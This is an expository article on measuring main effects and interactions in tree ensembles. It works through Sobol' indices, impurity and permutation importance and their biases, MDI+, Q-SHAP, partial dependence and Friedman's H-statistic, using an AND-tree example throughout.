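# Measuring main effects and interactions in tree ensembles

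## Sums of trees, main effects and interactions

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are standard tools for tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is an input. A person can read one small tree at a glance, but a sum of several hundred is hard to interpret. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go", and added that in some applications, such as medical experiments, it is critical to understand which interaction of variables makes the predictions accurate.

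Researchers have developed post-hoc scores, which a user computes from the ensemble after training. Some rate each input as a whole. Others are meant to separate an input's main effect from its interactions. The main effect is the part of the prediction that depends on that input alone. Interactions are the parts that depend on two or more inputs jointly and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce.

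The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) favour this approach in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, arguing that post-hoc explanations are approximations and may deviate from the model. The two approaches overlap, though, since their procedure also starts with a trained ensemble of shallow trees, which it rewrites in an exactly equivalent form.

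### Growing trees and adding them up

A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input with a threshold. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe the usual way to grow one. Starting with all the training data, the algorithm searches every input and threshold and keeps the split that leaves the smallest total error in the two resulting groups. It repeats this within each group until it meets a stopping rule, such as a minimum number of cases. For a numerical target, the prediction in each final group (a leaf) is the mean of the training targets there. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best immediate split even when a split that looks useless would allow a much better one at the next level.

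Because every test cuts along a single axis, each leaf is a box in the space of inputs, and the tree is constant on each box. Horiguchi, Pratola and Santner (2020), in *Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees*, give a small example on the unit square. The tree first tests whether $x_2 < 0.7$ and then, for the cases that pass, whether $x_1 < 0.2$. The point (0.9, 0.6) passes the first test and fails the second, so it gets the constant that belongs to the box $x_1 \ge 0.2$, $x_2 < 0.7$. In general

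$$T(x) = \sum_m v_m \prod_{j \in S_m} \mathbf{1}(l_{mj} \le x_j < u_{mj}),$$

where $v_m$ is the value of leaf $m$, $S_m$ is the set of inputs tested on the way to it, and each indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not.

Single trees are unstable, so a fresh sample from the same population can produce a very different tree. Random forests reduce this instability by averaging many trees. The algorithm grows each tree on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the training data, and chooses the input for each split from a random subset of the inputs. A formula that Wright and colleagues give for the variance of an average shows why the subsets help. If each of $B$ trees has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $\rho\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\sigma^2/B$. Adding trees shrinks only the second term. Without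 the subsets, a few strong inputs would appear near the top of every tree and keep $\rho$ high.

Boosting builds its trees one after another. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 1999) describes a least-squares version in which the model starts as the mean of the targets. The algorithm then computes the residuals (the current model's errors), fits a small tree to them, adds that tree to the model, usually scaled down by a factor called the learning rate, and repeats. For other measures of error, it uses the gradient of the loss instead of the residuals. Forests usually contain deep trees and boosted models shallow ones, but both are weighted sums of trees and therefore weighted sums of boxes.

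### What counts as an interaction

*Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) gives the definition that most later work relies on. A function $F$ has an interaction between $x_j$ and $x_k$ if the effect on $F$ of changing $x_j$ depends on the value of $x_k$. Otherwise, $F$ is the sum of a function that does not involve $x_j$ and one that does not involve $x_k$. If $x_j$ interacts with no other input, it contributes a separate term $f_j(x_j)$, and $F$ is additive in $x_j$.

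*Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) gives an example table of average predictions for two inputs. The averages are 100, 90 and 70 at three values of the first input when the second is 0, and 120, 110 and 90 when the second is 1. Raising the second input adds 20 in every row, so the two do not interact. If any one of the six cells changed, the difference would no longer be the same in every row, which is what an interaction means. Interaction is a property of the function, so it does not depend on whether the inputs are correlated in the data.

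Tree size therefore limits interactions. A tree with one split (a stump) depends on only one input. Grouping stumps that split on the same input shows that a sum of stumps is a sum of one-input functions, with no interactions. In a tree of depth two, the path to any leaf tests at most two inputs, so each leaf's term in the formula above involves at most two. An ensemble of such trees is therefore a sum of functions of single inputs and pairs. Yang and colleagues state more generally that trees of depth $d$ produce interactions among at most $d$ inputs.

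Friedman's bound instead uses the number of leaves. With $n$ inputs, a tree with $L$ leaves has interactions of order at most $\min(L-1, n)$, and the bound for the largest tree in a sum also holds for the whole sum. Depth sometimes gives a tighter bound. A tree that splits on $x_1$ at the top, on $x_2$ to the left and on $x_3$ to the right has four leaves, so Friedman's bound allows a three-way interaction, but the path to each leaf uses only two inputs.

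The converse is false. As Friedman and Popescu warn, two inputs can share a path without interacting. For example, a tree might split on $x_1$ and then, on both sides, on $x_2$ at 0.5, with leaf values 0 and 1 on the left and 2 and 3 on the right. Crossing the $x_2$ threshold adds exactly 1 on either side, so the tree is additive even though it has depth two. Interactions in different trees can also cancel when the trees are summed, so finding out which inputs interact requires examining the whole sum.

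Friedman also used tree size as a rough test for interactions. He used an outlier-resistant form of boosting to predict the titanium content of 13,317 garnet samples from other chemicals and the geological setting. Its average absolute error was 0.57 times that of the best constant prediction with two-leaf trees, and 0.43 times with six-leaf trees. When the task was to predict income from 9,409 questionnaires filled in by shopping-mall customers, the same change lowered this ratio only from 0.61 to 0.59. So interactions matter for predicting titanium content but hardly at all for predicting income. The comparison does not show which inputs interact, or how strongly.

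### The decomposition for independent inputs

To measure strength, one has to cut the function into pieces:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \cdots + f_{12\ldots n}(x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

The equation has $2^n$ terms: a constant, a function for each input, a function for each pair, and so on. Statisticians call this the functional decomposition, or functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). The equation alone does not determine the terms. Yang and colleagues point out that a pair term can absorb a main effect without changing any prediction, because subtracting any function of $x_1$ from $f_1$ and adding it to $f_{12}$ leaves the total the same.

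One condition removes this freedom when the inputs are independent. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, works with inputs uniform on [0,1] and requires each term to average to zero over each of its own inputs. (The decomposition itself is older; *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) credits Hoeffding's work of 1948.) The terms then follow one by one:

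$$f_0 = E[f], \qquad f_j = E[f \mid x_j] - f_0, \qquad f_{jk} = E[f \mid x_j, x_k] - f_0 - f_j - f_k.$$

The main effect of $x_j$ is the average output at a given value of $x_j$, minus the overall average. The interaction of a pair of inputs is the average output at given values of both, minus the overall average and the two main effects. The assumption of uniform inputs is a convenience. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) states the result for any independent inputs, provided the output has finite variance, and the terms are still unique.

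Under this condition the terms are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Dividing each term's variance by the output variance gives the Sobol' indices, which are never negative and sum to 1. The first-order index $S_j$ is the share of variance due to the main effect of $x_j$, and the second-order index $S_{jk}$ is the share due to the interaction of $x_j$ and $x_k$ alone. The total index $T_j$ is the sum of the shares for the main effect of $x_j$ and every interaction that includes it. Because each interaction counts once for every input in it, the total indices sum to more than 1 unless the function is additive.

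The gap between $T_j$ and $S_j$ is the share of variance from interactions that involve $x_j$, and it can account for all of $T_j$. Horiguchi and colleagues use the function $(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_3 - 0.5)$ with uniform inputs. The product averages to zero over either $x_1$ or $x_2$, so neither input has a main effect and $S_1 = S_2 = 0$. But the product has variance 1/144 and the $x_3$ term has variance 3/144, so $S_{12}$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ all equal 1/4. A user who looked only at first-order indices would discard $x_1$ and $x_2$, which together account for a quarter of the variance.

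Sobol' indices also measure the error from simplifying a model. If one keeps only the terms up to some order, the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, equals the sum of the indices of the omitted terms. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) reports the effect of omitting higher-order terms on simulated targets with three-way interactions. Its boosted model, MJBoost, had an error of 0.017 standard deviations of the target, which rose to 0.185 without the terms of order three and above. An explainable boosting machine, which allows only main effects and pairs, had an error of 0.206. Even that error, when squared, is only about 4 percent of the variance, so whether the loss matters depends on the use. On pure products of five or six inputs, the pairs-only model did no better than a constant.

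### The AND tree

A small example, the AND tree, illustrates these ideas, and later sections apply each score to it. It has two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both uniform on [0,1], and outputs 1 when both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The tree first splits on $x_1$ at 0.5. The low side is a leaf with value 0, and the high side splits on $x_2$ at 0.5.

The output is 1 on a quarter of the square, so $f_0 = 1/4$. Since it only takes the values 0 and 1, its variance is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{16}$. Now fix $x_1$. If it is above 0.5, the output is 1 half of the time, depending on $x_2$, and the average is 1/2; if it is below, the average is 0. Subtracting $f_0$ gives a main effect of $+1/4$ on the high side and $-1/4$ on the low side, with variance 1/16. By symmetry the same holds for $x_2$. The interaction is the remainder in each quarter of the square:

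| Inputs above 0.5 | Output | $f_0$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| neither | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The interaction is always $1/4$ or $-1/4$, so its variance is 1/16 as well. The three variances add up to the total variance, 3/16, so $S_1 = S_2 = S_{12} = 1/3$.

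Each total index is therefore 2/3. A formula in Sobol′'s paper gives the same number. By this formula, the total variance for $x_1$ is half the average squared change in output when one redraws $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone. Redrawing $x_1$ changes the output by 1 if $x_2$ is high and the old and new values of $x_1$ lie on opposite sides of 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each condition has probability 1/2, so the average squared change is 1/4. Half of that is 1/8, and dividing by the output variance, 3/16, gives 2/3.

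A logical AND is two thirds main effect because high $x_1$ raises the output on average, and the zero-average condition assigns that rise to $x_1$. Read leaf by leaf, the tree would be all interaction, since the only leaf with a nonzero value tests both inputs. Yang and colleagues call their procedure for moving such averages into the main effects purification. They write the pair's values as a grid, here three zeros and a 1, subtract the row and column averages, and add these to the main effects, repeating until the averages are all zero. For the AND tree, this gives the last column of the table. The resulting main effects are also the most a sum of stumps could capture. The best additive approximation predicts 3/4 when both inputs are high, 1/4 when one is, and $-1/4$ when neither is, and it misses the third of the variance that comes from the interaction.

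A variance share depends on both the function and the distribution of its inputs. The shares of one third here depend on the thresholds as well as on the AND. If both thresholds move to 0.9, so that each condition holds a tenth of the time, the interaction's share rises to about 82 percent, and it falls to about 5 percent if both move to 0.1.

### Three questions for any score

For the AND tree, the function is known and the arithmetic is exact. Neither is true of a real ensemble, so three questions need separate answers: what a score measures in the model, how well the computation estimates that quantity, and whether the model matches the process that generated the data.

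A Sobol′ index has a clear meaning for any function of independent inputs, but Sobol′ estimates it by Monte Carlo, with three evaluations of the model at random points in each trial, so the estimate has sampling error. More trials reduce that error but don't correct errors in the model itself. Friedman and Popescu note that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship, for instance when inputs are strongly correlated, and that chance fluctuations in the training sample can also introduce them. Even a perfect estimate of the model's interactions will include these spurious ones.

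Correlation also makes the definitions ambiguous. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the AND tree were always equal. The output would be 1 exactly when $x_1$, and therefore $x_2$, exceeds 0.5, so one could attribute the effect to either input, or split it between them in any proportion, without changing any prediction. Real inputs are seldom identical, but they are usually dependent, and the decomposition is then no longer unique without further rules. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes a generalized version that restores uniqueness under different assumptions.

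## One score per feature: impurity and permutation importance, from 1984

The oldest importance scores for trees give each input a single number rather than dividing the model into parts. Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) goes back to *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, and is still the default for random forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Breiman introduced permutation importance with random forests in 2001. Both scores respond to interactions, but neither shows how much of an input's score comes from them.

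### Adding up the fall in error

MDI reuses the quantity that guides the growth of a tree. For a numerical target, the impurity of a group of cases is the variance of their target values, which is also the average squared error from predicting the group's mean. Splitting a group $A$ into $A_L$ and $A_R$, which hold fractions $q_L$ and $q_R$ of its cases, lowers the impurity by

$$\Delta(A) = \mathrm{Var}(A) - q_L\,\mathrm{Var}(A_L) - q_R\,\mathrm{Var}(A_R).$$

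*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) gives the rest of the calculation. An input's total in one tree is the sum of $\Delta(A)$ over the splits that test it, each weighted by the fraction of all cases that reach $A$. Its MDI in a forest is the average of these totals over the trees. For classification, software often measures impurity with the Gini index, and the score is then called Gini importance. With two classes, the Gini index is twice the variance of a 0/1 target, so it ranks the inputs in the same order as variance does.

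In the AND tree, the output has variance 3/16 before any split. The root split on $x_1$ leaves no variance on the low side and 1/4 on the high side. Each side holds half of the cases, so the average remaining variance is 1/8, and $x_1$ scores $3/16 - 1/8 = 1/16$. The split on $x_2$ then removes all the variance on the high side, so $x_2$ scores $1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/8$. The function is symmetric in the two inputs, but $x_2$ scores twice as much because the tree splits on it later.

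The functional decomposition explains the gap. The root split averages over $x_2$, so it can capture only the main effect of $x_1$, which has variance 1/16. The second split captures the main effect of $x_2$ and the whole interaction, each with variance 1/16. Splitting on $x_2$ first would give the same function but swap the scores. Since the two splits are equally good at the root, chance variation in the training sample determines which input gets the higher score.

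Averaging over trees removes this asymmetry. If half of the trees in a forest split first on one input and half on the other, both inputs score 3/32, which is the main effect plus half of the interaction. Scornet found that MDI is ill-defined for single trees in a multiplicative model, and concluded that only an average over many trees gives a consistent value. For additive models with independent inputs, the MDI of $x_j$ approaches the variance of $f_j(x_j)$, which is the first-order Sobol′ index before division by the output variance.

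A user who has only the scores cannot tell which situation applies. The function $\tfrac12\mathbf{1}(x_1>0.5)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\mathbf{1}(x_2>0.5)$ has no interaction, and its MDIs are also 1/16 and 1/8.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance, or mean decrease in accuracy, can be computed without looking inside the trees. It uses each tree's out-of-bag cases, which are the ones left out of that tree's bootstrap sample. The tree predicts these cases twice, first with their original values and then with the values of one input shuffled among them. The importance of that input is the drop in accuracy, averaged over the trees. For a numerical target, the rise in squared error replaces the drop in accuracy.

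The AND tree makes no mistakes on the original data. Shuffling $x_1$ is equivalent to redrawing it, which changes the output in a quarter of cases, as in the earlier calculation of the total Sobol′ index. The importance of $x_1$ is therefore 1/4, and by symmetry so is that of $x_2$. For any accurate model of independent inputs, permutation importance in squared error is the total Sobol′ index on a different scale. Each input's score includes every interaction involving that input, so the interaction in the AND tree counts in full toward both scores. Here too, an additive function can produce the same scores. In the example above, setting both weights to $1/\sqrt2$ gives each input a score of 1/4.

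Combining main effects and interactions in one score can be an advantage for screening. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, point to genetic markers that matter mainly in combination with other markers. Forests can find such markers more efficiently than tests of one marker at a time, but the user still has to find out what a high-scoring marker interacts with.

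### Noise that scores well

The same study by Strobl and colleagues showed that a high score can also come from the way an input is coded. They simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no target and five inputs, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one experiment, no input had any bearing on the target, yet the continuous input and those with many categories had much higher average Gini importance over 1,000 runs than the others. In another, only the two-category input was informative, moving the probability of a "yes" from 0.3 to 0.7, but Gini importance did not identify it as the informative one.

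Impurity importance favors inputs with more possible splits, because the search for the best split gives them more chances to produce a good one by chance. Two unordered categories allow one split, four allow seven, and twenty allow 524,287. Bootstrap sampling increases this bias by exaggerating chance associations in the data.

Permutation importance was less biased but still unreliable. It averaged near zero for uninformative inputs, but it varied more between runs for those with many categories, so one of them could easily rank first in a single run. The informative input ranked first in 19 percent of runs with the weakest signal (probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55) and in 93 percent with the strongest. Strobl and colleagues recommended conditional inference forests, which choose an input by a significance test before looking for a threshold. Combined with subsampling without replacement,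 these forests raised the two rates to 37 and 99 percent.

Conditional inference forests also did well in a recent benchmark. In *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026) fitted standard models to the inputs that each method ranked highest. The forests came fourth of 17 methods on 22 classification datasets and third of 18 on eight regression datasets. But they still rank each input by its total impurity decrease.

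Deep trees create another problem. No split raises the impurity of the training data, so an irrelevant input can gain MDI but never lose it. If every input is noise and the tree isolates every case, the MDIs add up to the entire sample variance of the target. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that the expected total MDI of the noise inputs is at most a constant times

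$$\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $p$ the number of inputs, $d$ the maximum depth and $m$ the minimum leaf size. Halving the leaf size doubles the bound, which is bad news for random forests, with their deep trees and small leaves. The proof assumes that the noise inputs are independent of each other and of the relevant inputs.

Li and colleagues based their correction on another formula for MDI. As a case moves down a tree, the mean target of its current group changes at every split. Let $f_{T,k}(x)$ be the sum of the changes at splits on $x_k$. The MDI of $x_k$ is then the average of $f_{T,k}(x_i)\,y_i$ over the training cases, which is a covariance because $f_{T,k}$ averages to zero. The formula shows the flaw in MDI, which uses the same training targets to determine $f_{T,k}$ and to evaluate it. Their corrected score, MDI-oob, takes the average over the out-of-bag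 cases instead. On simulated and genomic data, its AUC (the probability that a relevant input ranks above an irrelevant one) was often 5 to 10 percent higher than that of other measures.

*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduces a faster correction. It removes the bias towards inputs with many categories and takes almost no longer to compute than ordinary impurity importance.

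Neither correction separates main effects from interactions. In the AND tree, the group mean for a case with both inputs high rises from 1/4 to 1/2 at the first split and to 1 at the second. Repeating this for all four quarters of the square shows that $f_{T,1}$ is exactly the main effect of $x_1$, while $f_{T,2}$ is the main effect of $x_2$ plus the interaction. Fresh data would give the same averages, 1/16 and 1/8.

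### Correlated inputs

Shuffling a column breaks its link with the target and also its links with the other columns, so a high score can reflect either. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, distinguish an input's marginal importance from its importance given the other inputs. In their example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher death rates, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill. Shuffling also creates combinations of values that are rare or absent in the data. The model's predictions are unreliable for these combinations, as Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025) warn in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*.

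Strobl and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a linear model with twelve inputs. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so the two groups should have had matching scores. Over 500 runs, permutation importance greatly overstated the importance of the correlated group.

Their remedy, conditional permutation importance, shuffles an input only among cases with similar values of the inputs that correlate with it. In each tree, the thresholds on those other inputs form a grid, and the method shuffles values only within each cell. With this method, the inputs with the largest coefficients in the simulation had nearly equal scores in both groups. Correlated inputs with small or zero coefficients still scored too high, but by much less.

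This changes how the score treats correlation but not interactions. With independent inputs, the conditional and ordinary versions agree, so both inputs of the AND tree still score 1/4. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal, shuffling $x_1$ among cases with high $x_2$ would never move it across its threshold. Both inputs would score zero because each is redundant given the other, even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

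*FACT* (Chi, Fan and Lv, 2023) replaces the score with a significance test. The null hypothesis is that $x_j$ is independent of the target given all the other inputs. One forest predicts the target from the other inputs, a second predicts $x_j$ from them, and the test multiplies the two prediction errors for each case. Under the null hypothesis, these products would average to zero if the forests estimated the conditional means exactly. Estimation errors can bias the test, so FACT trains the forests on more data than it uses for each test statistic. It then converts several statistics to e-values and averages them. An e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so its probability of reaching 20 is then at most 5 percent.

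In one simulation, the target was $5x_1 + 2x_{11}$ plus noise, with 30 inputs in all. The input $x_2$ had no effect of its own but was correlated with $x_1$. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each measure ranked $x_2$ above the relevant input $x_{11}$:

| Cases | Correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | MDI | Permutation | Conditional permutation | FACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
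| 60 | 0.8 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 29 | 0 |

More data did not help MDI or ordinary permutation importance. Conditional permutation needed the larger sample to do reasonably well.

Interactions also affect the test's power. When Chi and colleagues used a target that included $\sin(\pi x_{11}x_{12})$, with inputs centred on zero, the older test on which FACT builds had no power to detect either $x_{11}$ or $x_{12}$. FACT adds versions of the test with squared transformations, which can detect inputs that act through curves or interactions. A positive result still means only that the input adds some information beyond what the other inputs provide, so it does not distinguish a main effect from an interaction.

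Researchers have disagreed about the direction of the correlation bias. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* contrasts the results of Strobl and colleagues with a report by Nicodemus and Malley that forests split more often on uncorrelated inputs. A simulation by Agarwal and colleagues suggests how both can happen. They generated 250 cases with 100 inputs, 50 of them correlated with each other, and made six of those 50 relevant. As the correlation rose, the correlated inputs received a smaller share of the splits because they could substitute for one another, and independent noise inputs received a larger share. When the signal was weak and the correlation high, MDI ranked the independent noise above the relevant inputs. Correlation can therefore raise the importance of an irrelevant input that has a strong neighbour,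 as in the table above, or lower the importance of a relevant input that has many substitutes.

### MDI as an R-squared

Agarwal and colleagues trace several of these faults to an implicit linear regression. Each split in a tree defines a column of numbers that are positive for cases that go left, negative for cases that go right, and zero for cases that never reach the split. An ordinary regression of the target on all these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. A regression on only the columns for splits on $x_k$ has an $R^2$ (the share of the target's variance it explains) equal to the MDI of $x_k$ divided by the target's variance. Scornet had already shown that the MDIs of all inputs together give the tree's $R^2$.

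For the AND tree, the column of the root split has an $R^2$ of 1/3 and the column of the second split has 2/3. But the second column is zero whenever $x_1$ is low, so it is a function of both inputs. It counts towards $x_2$ alone only because $x_2$ is the input that the split tests. (A later score, XMDI, divides impurity between single features and pairs.)

The regression view also shows that MDI is an $R^2$ on training data, with no penalty for using many columns. MDI+, which dates from 2023, changes the regression in four ways:

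1. It adds the raw values of $x_k$ as a further column, since trees need many splits to follow a smooth trend.
2. It uses a penalised regression, which may be logistic for classes or resistant to outliers.
3. It predicts each case with coefficients fitted without that case, holding the columns of all other inputs at their means.
4. It compares these predictions with the target by $R^2$ or another measure that suits the problem.

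For their main tests, Agarwal and colleagues took the inputs from four real datasets and simulated the targets, so they knew which inputs were relevant. MDI+ often had an AUC more than 10 percent above its closest competitor's, and the gains were largest when the data were noisy. In the correlation experiment, it ranked the relevant inputs first at every level. One of the simulated targets was a sum of three ANDs, each like the AND tree. The test on that target measured only whether the six inputs ranked above the rest, so a method could get a perfect result without indicating which inputs formed pairs.

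They also used MDI+ to find genes that predict how 472 cancer cell lines respond to 24 drugs. Earlier work on the same data had identified some such genes, and MDI+ ranked all but one of them in the top five for the relevant drug. The exception, *MDM2*, ranked 17th with MDI+, 35th with MDI and 53rd with permutation importance. MDI+ also gave the most stable rankings for 22 of the 24 drugs, with the fewest different genes appearing in its top ten across 32 random splits of the data.

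Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) extend the method to individual predictions in *Local MDI+*. The score of $x_k$ for one case is the sum of the case's values in the columns for $x_k$, each multiplied by its column's regression coefficient. To test the scores on twelve real datasets, they kept only the top-ranked inputs for each case, replaced the others with averages, and retrained a forest. Performance was on average 10 percent better than with rankings from LIME or TreeSHAP. LIME fits a simple model around each case, and TreeSHAP computes SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. Both versions of MDI+ assign every column to a single input, even if it depends on several, so neither separates interactions from main effects.

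### Dividing R-squared among the inputs

The Shapley value, from game theory, removes the dependence on split order more directly. An input's Shapley value is its average gain in $R^2$ over all possible orders of adding the inputs to the model. In the AND tree, adding $x_1$ first raises $R^2$ from 0 to 1/3, and adding it second raises $R^2$ from 1/3 to 1. The average gain is 1/2, and it is the same for $x_2$. As in the balanced forest, each input gets its main effect and half of the interaction.

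The number of subsets doubles with every input, so direct calculation soon becomes impractical. *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) introduced Q-SHAP, a faster exact method for boosted trees. When a subset leaves out an input, Q-SHAP follows both branches at each split on that input and weights them by their shares of the training data. The squared error then expands into a term in the prediction, which existing algorithms for SHAP values can compute, and a term in the squared prediction, which Q-SHAP computes by summing over pairs of leaves instead of subsets of inputs. Since each boosted tree fits the errors left by earlier ones, Q-SHAP can process the trees one at a time and add up their reductions in squared error.

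On stock-market data with 100 inputs, Q-SHAP took 41 seconds, while two methods that estimate similar quantities by sampling, SAGE and SPVIM, took 26 and 138 hours. Q-SHAP was also the most accurate of the three in simulations with known answers.

Those simulations also show how much a single number can leave out. Jiang and colleagues used three independent 0/1 inputs, equal to 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. When the target is $4x_1 - 5x_2 + 6x_3$ plus a little noise, the true shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 21 and 29 percent of the variance. Adding $3x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$ changes them to 44 and 13 percent, and the shares alone do not show that this comes mostly from changes in the main effects. Averaged over the other inputs, the effect of $x_1$ grows from 4 to 5.6 and that of $x_2$ shrinks from −5 to −3.2. Interactions account for only about 3 percent of the variance under the functional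 decomposition.

*qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents software that applies the method to models from the boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The software includes a faster algorithm for symmetric trees, in which all splits at the same depth test the same input. In the paper's tests on such trees, this algorithm was 26.5 to 590.9 times as fast as the original.

Their main example is a model that predicts median house prices in 20,640 Californian census areas from nine inputs. Its $R^2$ on the training data is 0.765, of which 0.466 is assigned to median income, 0.115 to closeness to the ocean, 0.067 to longitude and 0.059 to latitude. The model has 50 trees of depth two, so it can contain interactions between pairs of inputs. Longitude and latitude are an obvious candidate because together they give a location, but a model in which they act separately could produce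 the same two shares.

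## Partial dependence and the H-statistic, 2001 to 2008

Friedman's 2001 paper on gradient boosting introduced partial dependence, which tracks how a model's predictions vary with chosen inputs while averaging over the rest. Applied to longitude and latitude together, it can show whether the model combines them into a location or adds two separate effects. In 2008, Friedman and Popescu used partial dependence to construct the H-statistic, which measures how strongly inputs interact in a fitted model.

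### Averaging over the other inputs

The partial dependence of a model $F$ on a chosen set of inputs $x_s$ is the average prediction when one fixes those inputs and lets the others vary as they do in the data. The definition and its estimate from $N$ cases are

$$F_s(x_s) = E\big[F(x_s, x_{\setminus s})\big], \qquad \hat F_s(x_s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_s, x_{i\setminus s}),$$

where $x_{i\setminus s}$ holds the values of all the other inputs in case $i$.

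*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) describes how to calculate partial dependence for one input. One copies the training data, sets that input to the same value in every row, predicts every row and averages the predictions. Repeating this for each value of the input gives a curve, and a coarse grid such as the deciles saves time on large datasets. For a pair of inputs, one overwrites two columns and gets a surface.

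Trees allow a shortcut for computing partial dependence. A case with weight 1 starts at the root. At a split on a chosen input, it follows the branch for its value. At any other split, it follows both branches, and its weight is divided in proportion to the training cases that went each way. The partial dependence is the weighted average of the predictions at the leaves it reaches. With correlated inputs, the shortcut can give a different answer from overwriting columns, because the proportions at each split come only from the training cases that reached it.

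When the inputs are independent, as in the AND tree, the partial dependence on $x_1$ minus the overall average is the main effect of $x_1$.

When inputs are correlated, partial dependence differs from the average prediction among cases that actually have a given value. For example, if $F = x_1 + x_2$ and both inputs are uniform on [0,1] and always equal, cases with $x_1 = 0.8$ have an average prediction of 1.6, because $x_2$ is also 0.8. The partial dependence at 0.8 is 1.3, because $x_2$ contributes its overall mean of 0.5. The partial dependence curve has a slope of 1, the coefficient of $x_1$ in the model, while the curve of average predictions among actual cases has a slope of 2. Partial dependence recovers the terms of an additive model whatever the correlation, but it uses predictions for combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 0.8$ with $x_2 = 0.1$.

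### From a sum to a statistic

If $x_j$ and $x_k$ do not interact, $F$ is the sum of a function without $x_j$ and a function without $x_k$. Averaging over the remaining inputs turns these into a curve in $x_k$ and a curve in $x_j$. Up to constants, they are the partial dependences on the single inputs. After shifting every function so that it averages zero over the data, this gives

$$F_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = F_j(x_j) + F_k(x_k).$$

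The H-statistic measures how far the fitted model departs from this equation at the data points:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big(\hat F_{jk} - \hat F_j - \hat F_k\big)^2}{\sum_i \hat F_{jk}^2}.$$

The sums run over the cases, with each function evaluated at case $i$. The result is the fraction of variance in the joint partial dependence that the two separate curves do not account for.

A second version tests one input against all the others. If $x_j$ interacts with nothing, then $F = F_j + F_{\setminus j}$, where $F_{\setminus j}$ is the partial dependence on every input except $x_j$. So

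$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big(F - \hat F_j - \hat F_{\setminus j}\big)^2}{\sum_i F^2}.$$

For three inputs, the numerator uses

$$\hat F_{jkl} - \hat F_{jk} - \hat F_{jl} - \hat F_{kl} + \hat F_j + \hat F_k + \hat F_l,$$

and the denominator is the sum of squares of $\hat F_{jkl}$. Subtracting the three pair functions removes each single-input curve twice, so the formula adds each one back once. *Woodelf++* (2026), which presents a fast algorithm for partial dependence in tree ensembles, defines the interaction among any number of inputs by the same alternating sum.

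In the AND tree, the joint partial dependence is the tree's output, which has variance 3/16. Subtracting the two single-input curves leaves the interaction, which has variance 1/16. So $H_{12}^2 = 1/3$, and $H_{12}$ is about 0.58. Because there are only two inputs, $H_1^2$ and $H_2^2$ are also 1/3.

For independent inputs, both versions translate into Sobol′ indices:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{S_{jk}}{S_j + S_k + S_{jk}}, \qquad H_j^2 = T_j - S_j.$$

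With dependent inputs, the value also reflects how often each combination occurs. Suppose each input of the AND tree is still high half the time, but both inputs are on the same side of 0.5 in 80 percent of cases. $H_{12}^2$ then falls to 1/6, although the function has not changed. If they are on the same side in only 20 percent of cases, it rises to 4/9.

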